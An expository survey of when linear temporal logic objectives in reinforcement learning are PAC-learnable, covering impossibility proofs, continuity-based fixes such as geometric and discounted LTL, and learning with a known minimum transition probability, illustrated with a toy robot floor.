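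The lower bound holds for a generative model, so it also holds for weaker access. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same principle to rewards over a known horizon of H steps. For a worst-case set Π of candidate policies, it gives a lower bound of order min(|A|^H, |Π|, |S||A|)/ε² with a generative model, which also applies to learners that must act in the environment step by step. This bound can be very large, but the learner knows every quantity in it before sampling.

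### From one formula to all the others

The two-door floors already rule out PAC learning for all of the owner's original formulas. The robot satisfies G ¬stairs exactly when it ends up at the dock, since the only alternative is to end up on the stairs. It stays at the dock once it arrives, so the same is true of G F dock and F G dock. (A run that never leaves the hall is an exception for G ¬stairs, but such runs have probability 0.)

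For other non-finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues build the environment from the parts of an uncommittable word: w_a, the repeated w_b, and the w_c and w_d that reverse the verdict after any number of repetitions. The environment follows the word:

1. The run passes through a chain of states whose labels are w_a and then w_b.
2. At the last state of w_b, the robot chooses between two actions. With probability 1 − p, either action sends it back to the start of w_b.
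3. With probability p, the robot leaves the loop on one of two tracks. One track repeats w_b forever. The other goes through w_c once and then repeats w_d forever.
4. The two floors differ only in which action leads to which track.

The good track, which corresponds to the dock, is the one that repeats w_b if the uncommittable word satisfies the formula, and the one with w_c and w_d if the word violates it. A run that leaves the loop satisfies the formula exactly when it takes the good track, however many times it has gone round the loop. Runs leave the loop with probability 1, so every policy has the same value for this formula as for "eventually reach the good track". The lower bound for F dock therefore applies unchanged.

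For example, the formula F (kitchen ∧ X dock) requires the robot to be in the kitchen at some moment and at the dock one step later. A word with no labels violates it and is uncommittable. Here w_a is empty, w_b and w_d are each a single unlabelled step, and w_c is *kitchen* followed by *dock*. The good track has a kitchen state, then a dock state, then an unlabelled state in which the robot stays. The bad track is an unlabelled state from the start.

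The construction needs |w_a| + 2|w_b| + |w_c| + |w_d| states. This number depends on the formula but not on p, so p can shrink while |S| stays fixed. The proof also relies on choosing the labels freely, which the definition of PAC-learnability allows because the bound must hold for every labelling function. Even if the learner knows the formula, the labels and every deterministic transition, it still has to find out which action leads to which track.

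### An independent proof for safety formulas

At about the same time, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved the impossibility for safety formulas in a different way. Their learner outputs a policy after every sample, and the guarantee limits how many of these policies may be bad.

In the robot example, the paper's environment has a hall and a storeroom. At each step in the hall, the robot can stay or move permanently to the storeroom. On one floor, the hall is safe and each step in the storeroom carries a small risk d of falling down the stairs. On another floor, the storeroom is safe and each step in the hall carries that risk. The formula is G ¬stairs, and its optimal value is 1 on both floors.

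A policy that is ε-optimal on the floor where the hall is safe must stay in the hall forever with probability at least 1 − ε. On the floor where the hall is risky, the same policy stays there until the robot falls, so it fails with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε is below ½, no policy is ε-optimal on both floors.

Suppose an algorithm outputs at most N bad policies with probability at least 0.9. Alur and colleagues consider its first K = 2N + 1 outputs on a floor where neither room has any risk. Each output is bad for at least one of the two risky floors. If at most N were bad for the floor with the safe hall and at most N were bad for the floor with the safe storeroom, there would be at most 2N outputs, but there are 2N + 1. These two events therefore cannot happen together, so their probabilities add up to at most 1.

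But if d is small enough, the robot gets through K samples on either risky floor without falling at least 90% of the time. For N = 1,000, a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per step is enough to ensure this. On each risky floor, the probability that the algorithm meets its guarantee and the robot never falls during sampling is then at least 0.8. Any record without a fall is at least as likely on the floor without risk, so each of these two events has probability at least 0.8 there too. This is a contradiction, because the two events are incompatible and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

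Alur and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of *robustness*. An objective is robust if the best policy for a sufficiently accurate model of the environment is also nearly the best in the environment itself. Unlike discounted rewards, safety formulas are not robust. Suppose the hall is perfectly safe and its only door always leads to the stairs. A model with errors of size d might include a probability d of falling at each step in the hall, and a probability d that the door leads somewhere safe forever. In the model, staying in the hall is certain to end in a fall and the door succeeds with probability d, so the best policy is to take the door. On the real floor that policy always fails. This happens for every d above zero, so making the model more accurate does not help unless the error is eliminated.

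### Two definitions of PAC

Yang and colleagues describe the theorem of Alur's group as a weaker version of their own. That is correct as far as formulas are concerned. The storeroom proof covers safety, and Alur and colleagues remark that a modified proof covers reachability, whereas the uncommittable words cover every non-finitary formula. The definitions of PAC are harder to compare, because they differ in two ways:

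| | Yang and colleagues | Alur and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the bound limits | Samples drawn before the learner outputs its policy | Bad policies among all those the learner ever outputs |
| What kind of bound counts | A polynomial | Any function |

Despite the second difference, the proof by Yang and colleagues rules out every function, as the proof by Alur's group does, which is a stronger result than ruling out polynomials. The two-door floors show why: the lower bound of Yang and colleagues exceeds any finite number when p is small enough.

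The first difference doesn't affect which formulas are learnable, as long as any finite bound counts. Suppose a learner can find a good policy from N samples. It can output arbitrary policies while it collects the samples and then repeat the good one forever, so it outputs at most N bad policies. Conversely, suppose that at most N of a learner's outputs are bad, except with probability δ/2. If we run it until it has output 2N/δ policies and pick one of them at random, that policy is bad with probability at most δ/2 + δ/2 = δ. A bound on bad outputs is still less useful to an owner, because the bad policies can come at any time and the learner doesn't identify them.

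### Existing algorithms on the two-door floors

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the number of samples that published algorithms need depends on the transition probabilities. They took several algorithms for LTL objectives from three earlier papers and ran them on the two-door MDP with the formula F dock. They used five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001 and 21 training lengths from 10 to 100,000 samples, with ε = 0.1. For each of the 105 combinations, they repeated the training until their estimate of the probability of learning an ε-optimal policy had a standard deviation of at most 0.01.

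The detailed results are for a version of Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action in each state, run with several discount factors. For every p, the probability of success rises from near 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grows. When p is smaller, it takes more samples to reach the same probability of success. The results were similar for the other algorithms and for a second task, a grid world in which p ranged only from 0.9 to 0.6 and training ran for up to 150,000 samples.

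Yang and colleagues write that the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of success grows "exponentially" as p decreases, which is misleading if read as exponential in 1/p. Their values of p are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each about 3.2 times smaller than the one before, so a number of samples proportional to 1/p also grows by a constant factor at each step. The lower bound grows this way, rising a hundredfold from 16 to 1,609 over the range they tested. An inefficient algorithm could need more samples, but the task does not require growth faster than 1/p.

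The experiments show that the dependence on p affects working algorithms at ordinary values such as 0.01. An owner who doesn't know p can't tell which curve applies, and so can't tell how much training is enough. The experiments test only a few algorithms, so they can't confirm a theorem about all algorithms, but the theorem is already proved and doesn't need confirming.

### What happens without each premise

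The theorem assumes that any environment is possible, that the learner doesn't know p, that the bound doesn't depend on p, and that the learner must reach whatever ε the user picks. Each assumption can be relaxed, with very different results.

**All environments.** For each N, the theorem provides some floor on which the learner fails, but that floor may not be realistic. Alur and colleagues note that existing algorithms do well in practice, and suggest that realistic environments may have additional structure that makes learning possible. A restriction on environments helps only if it excludes very small values of p, at least indirectly. Perez and colleagues, for instance, assume that the learner knows the ε-recurrence time T, the number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run visits every state of some inescapable set twice. On the two-door floors, the robot must first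 leave the hall, so p must be at least about ln(1/ε)/T, which is 0.003 if T = 1,000 and ε = 0.05.

**Unknown p.** An owner who knows p, or a positive lower bound on it, can calculate N. Algorithms that take the minimum transition probability as an input do this for general environments. The guarantee then depends on p being no lower than the number used. If the owner declares a minimum of 0.001 and stops after 1,609 samples, but the doors actually open once in a million pushes, there is a 99.8% chance that no door has opened and the learner has to guess.

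The learner needs to know more than which transitions are possible. That knowledge would be enough for the original pair, because the red door can lead to the dock on only one of the floors. But suppose that when the correct door opens, it leads to the dock 90% of the time and to the stairs 10% of the time, and that the other door does the reverse. Then both floors have the same possible transitions. The values of any policy on the two floors still add up to 1, and the optimum is 0.9 on each, so no policy is ε-optimal on both if ε is below 0.4. The lower bound is the same as before. Alur and colleagues cite a PAC algorithm by Fu and Topcu that assumes the learner knows the possible transitions. According to Yang and colleagues, that algorithm's guarantee also depends on the time the environment takes to reach a steady state.

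**A bound that doesn't depend on p**

If the number of samples may depend on p, a learner that doesn't know p can still identify which two-door floor it is on with certainty. It pushes until a door opens, which takes 1/p pushes on average. But if both doors are locked (p = 0), it never stops.

No stopping rule is reliable on every floor, even if the number of samples isn't limited in advance. Suppose an algorithm always stops eventually on the locked floor, where all policies are equally good. Then for some N, it stops there within N samples at least 99% of the time. Choose p so small that N pushes in a row all fail with probability 99%. On the two-door floors, at least 98% of the time, the algorithm stops before any door has opened. On one of those floors, it therefore outputs a bad policy at least 49% of the time.

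An algorithm can still learn an optimal policy in the limit. The algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues works in stages, and in stage k it assumes that the minimum transition probability is at least 1/2^k. If the true minimum is 10⁻⁶, the assumption is correct from stage 20 onwards. With probability 1, the algorithm outputs a suboptimal policy in only finitely many stages, but it cannot detect when the last of them has passed.

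Choosing a larger ε in advance doesn't help in general. With two doors, a robot that chooses at random succeeds half the time, which is good enough for ε = ½. But with a hundred doors, only one of which leads to the dock, there are a hundred possible floors, and any policy's values on them add up to 1. For ε = 0.8, a good enough policy needs a value of at least 0.2, so no policy is good enough on more than five floors. If no door has opened during training, there is therefore some floor on which the learner has at most a 5% chance of returning a good enough policy.

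The learner can instead report how good its policy is. Yang and colleagues give the example of an algorithm by Ashok and colleagues that runs for a fixed time, then returns a policy and a value of ε that it can guarantee. This avoids overstating what the algorithm has learned in limited time, but the ε it returns may be 1. On the two-door floors, such an algorithm can guarantee nothing until a door has opened.

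### Average reward has the same problem

The same limit applies to long-run average reward, an objective that doesn't involve logic. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step at the dock and 0 for every step elsewhere. On the two-door floors, a robot that reaches the dock gets an average reward of 1, even if it spent a billion steps in the hall first, and a robot that ends up on the stairs gets 0. A policy's expected average reward therefore equals its probability of satisfying F dock, and the lower bound on N is the same.

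Alur and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their storeroom proof, because average reward can express safety. The reward is 1 at each step until the first violation and 0 from then on, so a run's average reward is 1 if it never violates the formula and 0 otherwise. A PAC algorithm for average reward would therefore also be a PAC algorithm for safety formulas.

Discounted reward depends on how long the robot takes to reach the dock, unlike the long-run average and the formula F dock. With a discount factor of 0.99 and p = 10⁻⁶, a reward of 1 on arrival has an expected discounted value of about 0.0001 even under the best policy, so a robot that pushes the wrong door forever loses almost nothing.

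## Continuity, and discounted versions of the logic

Discounted reward is PAC-learnable and F dock is not, although both are defined over infinite runs. The difference is due to continuity, which has two senses here. An objective is continuous in the run if a long enough beginning of the run nearly determines its score. It is continuous in the environment if a tiny change in the transition probabilities cannot cause a large change in a policy's value. Discounted reward is continuous in both senses, while F dock and G ¬stairs are continuous in neither. Researchers have designed variants of LTL to fix this.

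### Continuity in the run

In general, an objective is a function f that gives every infinite word a score, and a policy's value is its expected score. For an LTL formula the score is 1 if the word satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so the expected score is the satisfaction probability. An objective is *uniformly continuous* if for every ε > 0 there is a horizon H such that

|f(w) − f(w′)| ≤ ε whenever w and w′ have the same first H labels.

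Suppose the robot earns 1 when it first reaches its dock, multiplied by 0.99 for each step it took. If two runs have the same first 299 labels and the dock is among them, the runs have the same score. If the dock isn't among them, both scores lie between 0 and 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 0.05. So H = 299 is enough for ε = 0.05.

The truth value of an LTL formula is uniformly continuous only if the formula is finitary. The only scores are 0 and 1, so two scores that differ by less than 1 are equal. Uniform continuity therefore requires that, for some H, any two words with the same first H labels agree on whether the formula is true, which is the definition of a finitary formula. Requiring only continuity would not admit any more formulas, because with finitely many labels the space of words is compact, and every continuous function on a compact space is uniformly continuous.

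Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, proved that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. Their proof turns the objective into a reward problem with a finite horizon:

1. Choose H so that runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε/3 of each other.
2. Give each run the score of a representative, which has the same first H steps and then repeats one fixed state and action forever. The new score is within ε/3 of the old one and depends only on the first H steps.
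3. Treat every history of up to H steps as a state. Pay the new score as a reward at step H and nothing before.
4. Run a PAC algorithm for finite-horizon rewards, such as ORLC, with tolerance ε/3.

The learned policy's new score may be up to ε/3 too high, the best policy's may be up to ε/3 too low, and the algorithm adds an error of up to ε/3, for a total of at most ε. (The published proof splits ε into only two parts, omitting one of these errors, but the theorem still holds.) The horizon H depends only on the objective and ε, so the number of samples doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

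Treating histories as states makes ORLC's bound very large, because the bound grows with the number of states. The toy floor has six pairs of state and action, so it has more than 10²³² histories of 299 steps. A learner with a generative model can use far fewer samples, because direct estimation works as it does for finitary formulas, no matter how the score depends on the history. Its bound of m²kH²/ε² is roughly 6 × 10⁸ samples here. Finding the best policy in the estimated model may still take an impractical amount of computation.

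The condition is sufficient for PAC-learnability but not necessary. Yang and colleagues give an objective that scores 0 on the single word abaabaaab…, in which each block of a's is one longer than the last, and 1 on every other word. This objective isn't continuous, because a word can match that one for any finite number of steps, then differ and score 1. But a policy with finite memory produces that exact word with probability 0, so every such policy is optimal and a learner can output one without drawing a sample. The example is artificial and isn't an LTL objective. The same researchers' 2021 theorem shows that an LTL objective is PAC-learnable exactly when it is continuous.

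### Computing the horizon

The theorem guarantees that a suitable H exists, but an algorithm also has to find it. Yang and colleagues therefore prove a second version for *computable* objectives. An objective is computable if some program can read a word label by label and, for every n, output a number within 2⁻ⁿ of the word's score. The program outputs each number after finitely many steps, so it has read only finitely many labels by then. Any other word that begins with those labels gets the same number, so the two words' scores differ by at most 2 × 2⁻ⁿ. Every computable objective is therefore continuous.

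The learner can also compute H by running the program on every word of length 1, then of length 2, and so on, until the program no longer tries to read past the end of any word of that length. The search must end, again because the space of words is compact. The learner can then carry out the four steps above, so computable objectives are PAC-learnable even when the bound has to cover computation as well as samples. The truth value of F dock isn't computable in this sense. After a billion labels without a dock, a program still can't output a number guaranteed to be within ¼ of the score, because the score could be either 0 or 1.

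Yang and colleagues apply the result to three objectives whose learnability was unknown. The first is the discounted reward machine, an automaton that assigns rewards based on its own state. If no reward exceeds r, the rewards after step H add at most rγᴴ/(1 − γ), and the horizon follows directly from this bound.

The second is the objective in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019). The method translates an LTL formula into an automaton, gives a reward of 1 − γ₁ in accepting states, and discounts by γ₁ in those states and by γ₂ elsewhere. For fixed discount factors below 1, this objective is PAC-learnable. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the best policy for these rewards is guaranteed to be best for the formula only if the discount factors are close enough to 1,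 and how close they must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

The third is geometric LTL, a variant of the logic whose design makes more sense in light of the second kind of continuity.

### Continuity in the transition probabilities

Suppose the robot is in the hall and has only one action. At each step it leaves the hall for good with probability d, and otherwise it stays. The probability that it satisfies G hall is the limit of (1 − d)ⁿ as n grows, which is 1 if d = 0 and 0 if d is any positive number. Now pay the robot 1 − γ for each step in the hall, discounted by γ, so that staying forever is worth 1. The value becomes

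(1 − γ) / (1 − γ + γd),

which changes smoothly with d.

| Chance d of leaving at each step | Probability of G hall | Discounted reward, γ = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0.9999 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 0.990 |
| 10⁻² | 0 | 0.503 |

A general bound holds for discounted reward in any environment. Scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 − γ, so that a run's total lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a model of the environment gets the probability of any set of next states wrong by at most η, for every state and action. Then the value of any fixed policy in the model differs from its true value by at most

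γη / (1 − γ).

To see why, imagine that the run stops with probability 1 − γ at each step and pays out only where it stops. This has the same expected value as the discounted sum. The run takes γ/(1 − γ) steps on average before it stops, and at each step the model and the environment part ways with probability at most η. With γ = 0.99 the bound is 99η, and the hall comes very close to it when d is small. (If each reward can be as large as 1, the bound becomes γη/(1 − γ)².)

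The best policy in the model is therefore within 2γη/(1 − γ) of the best policy in the real environment. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) identify this as Kearns and Singh's simulation lemma in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, and point out that LTL has no counterpart.

If the score is continuous in the run, a policy's value is continuous in the transition probabilities. When the first H steps determine the score to within ε, an error of η per step changes the value by at most about Hη + 2ε, and both terms can be made small. Without continuity in the run, the value can jump when a possible transition becomes impossible, as it does in the hall. The value can also change very steeply with the probabilities without jumping. Suppose the hall's only door leads to the dock with probability p₁, to the stairs with probability p₂, and otherwise sticks. The probability of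 F dock is then p₁/(p₁ + p₂). If both probabilities are 10⁻⁶, raising p₁ by another 10⁻⁶ raises the value from ½ to ⅔.

Robustness is a related idea, but it concerns the choice of policy. A specification is robust if, for every environment M and every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that any policy that is optimal in a model within δ of M is ε-optimal in M. "Within δ" means that no single transition probability differs by more than δ. Discounted reward is robust, but Alur and colleagues found that safety formulas are not. They use this difference to prove that no step-by-step translation of safety formulas into discounted reward can guarantee that nearly optimal policies for the reward are nearly optimal for the formula.

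Robustness alone is not enough for a PAC guarantee, because δ may depend on M, which the learner doesn't know. If the objective is uniformly continuous, then for a given ε and number of states, the same δ works for every environment.

### Geometric LTL

Littman and colleagues apply the idea of a run that may stop at any moment to the operators of the logic. In *geometric LTL* (GLTL), each temporal operator other than X expires at each step with probability θ, independently of everything else. F_θ dock requires the robot to dock before the operator expires, and G_θ ¬stairs requires it to stay off the stairs until then.

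Yang and colleagues make this exact, including for nested operators. They give each operator a new proposition e, which is true at each step with probability θ, and rewrite the formula in ordinary LTL:

| GLTL formula | Ordinary LTL with expiry event e |
| --- | --- |
| F_θ φ | ¬e U φ |
| G_θ φ | φ U (φ ∧ e) |
| φ U_θ ψ | (φ ∧ ¬e) U ψ |

The score of a word is the probability that the rewritten formula is true, where only the expiry events are random. If the robot first docks at step n, the score for F_θ dock is λⁿ, where λ = 1 − θ. This is the probability that the operator has not expired by then. If the robot first falls at step n, the score for G_θ ¬stairs is 1 − λⁿ. If it never falls, the score is 1.

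In the hall example, the value of G_θ hall is θ/(θ + (1 − θ)d). With θ = 1 − γ this equals the discounted reward, so the last column of the table above also gives the values of G_θ hall for θ = 0.01. The value changes fastest near d = 0, where the slope has magnitude (1 − θ)/θ. For θ = 0.1 this is 9, so an error of 0.001 in d changes the value by less than 0.01.

GLTL can also express tasks that rewards attached to states cannot. Littman and colleagues consider a robot that has to reach a goal without entering a bad state, such as water. One route always spends one step in water and then reaches the goal. The other avoids water and reaches the goal with probability 1 − p, but with probability p it leaves the robot stuck in water forever. Suppose the reward is 1 for the goal, the penalty is r for every step in water, and the discount factor is 0.8. If p = 0.1, any r above 0.16 makes the second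 route better, as intended. If p = 0.3, no penalty makes it better, because the expected discounted time in water is 1.5 times as long on the second route as on the first, so raising r lowers the second route's value more. Under the formula (¬water) U_θ goal, the second route is better for every p below 1, because one step in water is already a failure and further steps make no difference.

To prove that GLTL is PAC-learnable, Yang and colleagues show that it is uniformly continuous. If every operator in the formula expires at the same step, labels after that step can't affect the result. With expiry probabilities θ₁, …, θₖ, this happens at any given step with probability θ₁ × … × θₖ, so two words with the same first H labels have scores that differ by at most

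(1 − θ₁ × … × θₖ)ᴴ.

For ε = 0.05 and θ = 0.01, a single operator gives H = 299, but two operators give about 30,000 and three give about 3 million. For some formulas, the bound is much too large. The result of G_θ F_θ dock, for example, is settled once the outer operator has expired and the inner one has expired at that step or later. This takes fewer than 500 steps with probability 95%.

### Discounted LTL

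A second variant drops the random expiry and discounts truth directly. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman introduced *discounted LTL* in 2014 for checking known systems. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, brought it to learning. Each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1, and each formula has a value between 0 and 1 on every word:

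| Formula | Value |
| --- | --- |
| a proposition | 1 if it holds at the first step, otherwise 0 |
| ¬φ | 1 minus the value of φ |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| X_λ φ | λ times the value of φ from the next step |
| φ U_λ ψ | the largest, over all i ≥ 0, of min(λⁱψᵢ, φ₀, λφ₁, …, λⁱ⁻¹φᵢ₋₁) |

In the last row, φᵢ and ψᵢ are the values of φ and ψ from step i onwards. As before, F_λ φ abbreviates true U_λ φ, and G_λ φ abbreviates ¬F_λ ¬φ.

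For a single operator, discounted LTL gives the same values as GLTL. F_λ dock is worth λⁿ if the robot first docks at step n, and G_λ ¬stairs is worth 1 − λᵐ if it first falls at step m. The two logics differ when operators are combined. For F dock ∧ G ¬stairs, GLTL multiplies the two values because the operators expire independently, while discounted LTL takes the smaller one.

Discounted LTL is PAC-learnable for the same reason as other uniformly continuous objectives. Two words with the same first H labels differ in value by at most λᴴ, where λ is the largest discount factor in the formula. With λ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the horizon is 299 steps, regardless of how many operators the formula contains. Alur and colleagues use essentially the construction described above, unrolling the environment for that many steps and keeping the history of labels in the state.

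Exact optimality is harder because it can require unlimited memory. Suppose a robot waits in the hall for a door that opens at random, then stays in the kitchen for as long as it chooses, and finally moves to the dock for good. The formula is F_λ₁ G_λ₂ kitchen ∧ F_λ₂ dock, with λ₁ smaller than λ₂. A longer stay in the kitchen raises the value of the first half and lowers that of the second, and the best compromise depends on how long the robot had to wait. With λ₁ = 0.9 and λ₂ = 0.99, the robot should stay for about 69 steps if it didn't wait at all, 127 if it waited 10 steps and 203 if it waited 20. The wait can be any length, so no finite memory is enough. In 2023, Alur and colleagues listed computing an optimal policy as an open problem, even when the transition probabilities are known. They show that if all operators share one discount factor, the formula is equivalent to a discounted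 reward machine, and finite memory is enough.

Discounting preserves more of the original logic than a fixed deadline does. Alur and colleagues point out that in LTL on traces of fixed length, G F dock and F G dock both mean that the robot is at the dock at the last step. The discounted versions remain distinct. F_λ G_λ dock favours one long stay that starts early, while G_λ F_λ dock favours frequent visits.

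Even so, the discounted patrolling formula no longer means "infinitely often". With λ = 0.99, a robot that alternates between hall and dock forever scores 0.99, because its worst gap is the one step before its first visit. A robot that alternates for a thousand steps and never docks again also scores 0.99, because its failure begins so late that the discounted loss is only about 0.00004, less than the 0.01 lost at the start.

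### When the altered formula ranks policies differently

Discounting can reverse the ranking of two policies, as a deadline can. On the toy floor, let the door on the long route again open with probability q at each attempt, so that F dock ranks that route higher for every q above zero. Under F_λ dock, the values are 0.9λ for the short route and

qλ / (1 − λ(1 − q))

for the long one. With λ = 0.99 and q = 0.5, the long route still wins, by 0.98 to 0.89. With q = 0.01, it loses by 0.50 to 0.89. GLTL gives the same numbers. To restore the original ranking, the designer has to choose λ so that 1 − λ is less than about q/9, and q is one of the unknown probabilities. A λ closer to 1 also means a longer horizon and therefore more samples.

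Choosing the rewards more cleverly does not avoid the problem. In their earlier framework, Alur and colleagues consider an environment shaped like the toy floor. They prove that for any discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history, there are transition probabilities for which the best policy for the rewards is not the best for reaching the goal.

For safety formulas, the reversal can be much larger. Suppose the robot falls down the stairs with probability 10⁻⁶ at each step it spends in the hall. It can instead move to a storeroom where it is safe forever, but it falls on the way with probability 0.01. Moving satisfies G ¬stairs with probability 0.99, and staying satisfies it with probability 0. Under G_λ ¬stairs with λ = 0.99, moving has value 0.9901 and staying has value 0.9999, so the best policy is to stay, even though the robot is then certain to fall eventually.

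Whether that is a mistake depends on how long the robot will be in service. If it runs for a thousand steps, the risk of a fall in the hall is 0.1%, and staying is the safer choice. If it runs for ten million, staying is almost certain to end in a fall. A discount factor therefore acts much like a soft deadline. A designer who knows the service life can set it sensibly, but choosing 0.99 because it is a common default changes the task.

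### Objectives that no program can compute

Yang's thesis extends the theory to objectives that are not computable, including every non-finitary LTL formula. It shows that nested limits of computable functions can represent such objectives. F dock needs only one limit, because its truth value is the limit of the truth value of "dock within n steps" as n grows. For G F dock, two nested limits work. As n grows, the truth value of "dock at some step between m and n" converges to that of "dock at some step from m onwards", which in turn converges to that of G F dock as m grows.

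Yang calls an objective *limit PAC-learnable* if a sequence of computable, PAC-learnable objectives approximates it, and gives sufficient conditions for this. The learner can have a PAC guarantee for each objective in the sequence, but it can't in general tell how far along the sequence it must go, for the same reason that the designer couldn't choose a deadline for the stuck door without knowing q.

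## Learning when the dynamics are partly known

Deadlines and discount factors make a task learnable by changing it. To keep F dock or G F dock as written, a designer can instead give the learner information about the environment, usually a lower bound on p_min, the smallest nonzero transition probability. The learner uses this bound mainly to work out which transitions are possible.

### What the graph decides

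The *graph* of the environment is its set of possible transitions. The graph alone determines the accepting end components of the product, and therefore the states from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. The only thing it does not determine is how likely the robot is to reach an accepting end component from states where success is uncertain.

A learner that never sees a fall on the short route gets the graph wrong, and values the short-route policy for G F dock at 1 instead of 0. Once the graph is right, small relative errors in the probabilities have a limited effect on the value. For example, if the hall's only door leads to the dock with probability p₁ and to the stairs with probability p₂, F dock has probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). If each estimate is right to within a factor of 1 ± η, this ratio is off by at most a factor of (1 + η)/(1 − η), even if p₁ and p₂ are both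 one in a million.

Something similar holds in every finite Markov chain. The probability of reaching a target is a ratio of two sums, and each term in those sums is a product of at most n transition probabilities, where n is the number of states. (This follows from the Markov chain tree theorem.) A relative error of η in each transition probability therefore changes the result by at most about 2nη, so η = ε/(4n) is enough to bring the learned policy within ε of the best. Estimating a probability p to within a relative error of η takes about 1/(pη²) samples. A learner with a generative model and a lower bound on p_min therefore needs of the order of

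n² / (p_min ε²)

samples of each state and action, up to constants and logarithms, where n now counts the states of the product. With ten product states, p_min = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, this is 4 million.

A learner that knows the graph but not p_min can sample each state and action until it has seen every possible successor often enough for the accuracy it wants. It will finish with probability 1 and will know when it has finished, but without p_min it can't bound the number of samples in advance. On the two-door floors, for example, it knows from the graph that the doors aren't locked, so it doesn't risk pushing forever.

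### How many samples reveal the graph

If a successor has probability at least p_min, then n samples of the state and action all miss it with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. To keep this below an error of δ_T per transition, the learner needs

n ≥ ln δ_T / ln(1 − p_min).

With δ_T = 0.01, that is 459 samples for p_min = 0.01, 4.6 million for p_min = 10⁻⁶, and 46 billion for p_min = 10⁻¹⁰. This is close to the best possible, because the lower bound for the two-door floors is 390 samples when p and δ are both 0.01.

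The learner has to get every transition right without knowing how many there are. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, observe that a state-action pair can have at most 1/p_min successors, since the probabilities add up to 1, so they divide the total error δ by the number of state-action pairs times 1/p_min. The toy floor has six pairs, so p_min = 0.01 allows up to 600 transitions. Keeping the total error at 0.01 takes 1,095 samples per pair, only 2.4 times as many as for a single transition.

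Seeing a transition proves that it is possible, so the learner needs the assumption about p_min only to conclude that a transition is impossible. It often needs few such conclusions. For example, to confirm that the hall and the dock form an end component under the long route, it has to sample the long route in the hall and one action at the dock, but not the short route.

### A time horizon in place of p_min

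In *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*, Fu and Topcu (2014) give the learner a time horizon T instead of p_min. T must be long enough that, from every state of the product, the best policy's chance of reaching an accepting end component within T steps is at most ε below its chance of ever reaching one. If the door to the dock opens with probability 0.01 at each push, T has to be at least 299 for ε = 0.05.

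The algorithm treats a state as known once it has estimated the state's transitions precisely enough. It plans T steps ahead in a model where reaching any unknown state counts as success. The resulting policy is either nearly optimal or likely to take the robot to an unknown state, where it learns more about the transitions. When every state is known, the algorithm returns a policy within 3ε of the optimum. The number of steps is polynomial in |S|, |A|, T, 1/ε and 1/δ. The size of the automaton affects this number only through T, because the robot only has to learn about the environment. In an eight-state example with T = 15 and ε = 0.01, all states were known after 274,968 steps, although the policy was already optimal at step 204,468.

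Some later papers, including that of Perez and colleagues, describe the assumption as a known graph, while *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) mentions only a known mixing time for the optimal policy. The original lists T among the inputs and not the graph, but the storeroom proof of Alur and colleagues shows that T alone cannot be enough. On both of the proof's floors, the one with a risky hall and the one with a risky storeroom, a robot in the hall can be inside an accepting end component after at most one step. T = 1 is therefore a valid horizon however small the risk d is. If the learner needed only T, a fixed number of samples would work for every d, which the proof rules out.

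The gap is in the test for known states, which requires a small estimated variance. A successor that the robot has never seen has an estimated variance of zero. Fu and Topcu write that the learner must have identified the graph once every state is known, but nothing in the test ensures this. The argument works if the graph is an extra input, so each of the later descriptions is right about half of the assumption. Fu and Topcu notice one case of the problem. If an action has always left the robot where it was, it may never move the robot, or it may do so on a later try. Their algorithm then sometimes restarts the robot in a random state, which keeps it from getting stuck but doesn't determine which possibility is true.

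### Learning from runs alone

Even when it knows p_min, a learner that can only start runs from the initial state can need far more samples than one with a generative model. Suppose ten doors stand in a row in front of the red and blue doors. Each opens with probability 0.1, and a failed push sends the robot back to the start. A robot that keeps trying gets through with probability 1, but needs about 11 billion pushes on average. Until then it can't learn anything about the red and blue doors, whereas a generative model would let it start in front of them. Each additional door multiplies the expected number of pushes by about ten, so no sample bound for this kind of access can be polynomial in both |S| and 1/p_min.

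Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, proved that a guarantee is still possible. Their learner is given a lower bound on p_min and upper bounds on the number of states and the number of actions per state. For each action, it keeps an upper and a lower bound on the probability of reaching the target, initially 1 and 0. It always tries an action with the highest upper bound, adjusts the bounds using averages over many visits, and stops when the upper and lower bounds at the initial state differ by less than ε.

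End components can prevent the upper bounds from falling to the true values. Suppose the long route is locked, so that pushing its door always leaves the robot in the hall, and the task is F dock. The short route is then the only way to succeed, and the hall's value is 0.9. But the upper bound for pushing the locked door equals the hall's upper bound, which is the maximum over all actions there, including that push. Both bounds therefore stay at their initial value of 1, however often the robot pushes the door. Brázdil and colleagues solve this by collapsing the end component into a single state and keeping only the actions that can leave it. The short route is then the only action left in the hall, and the hall's upper bound can fall.

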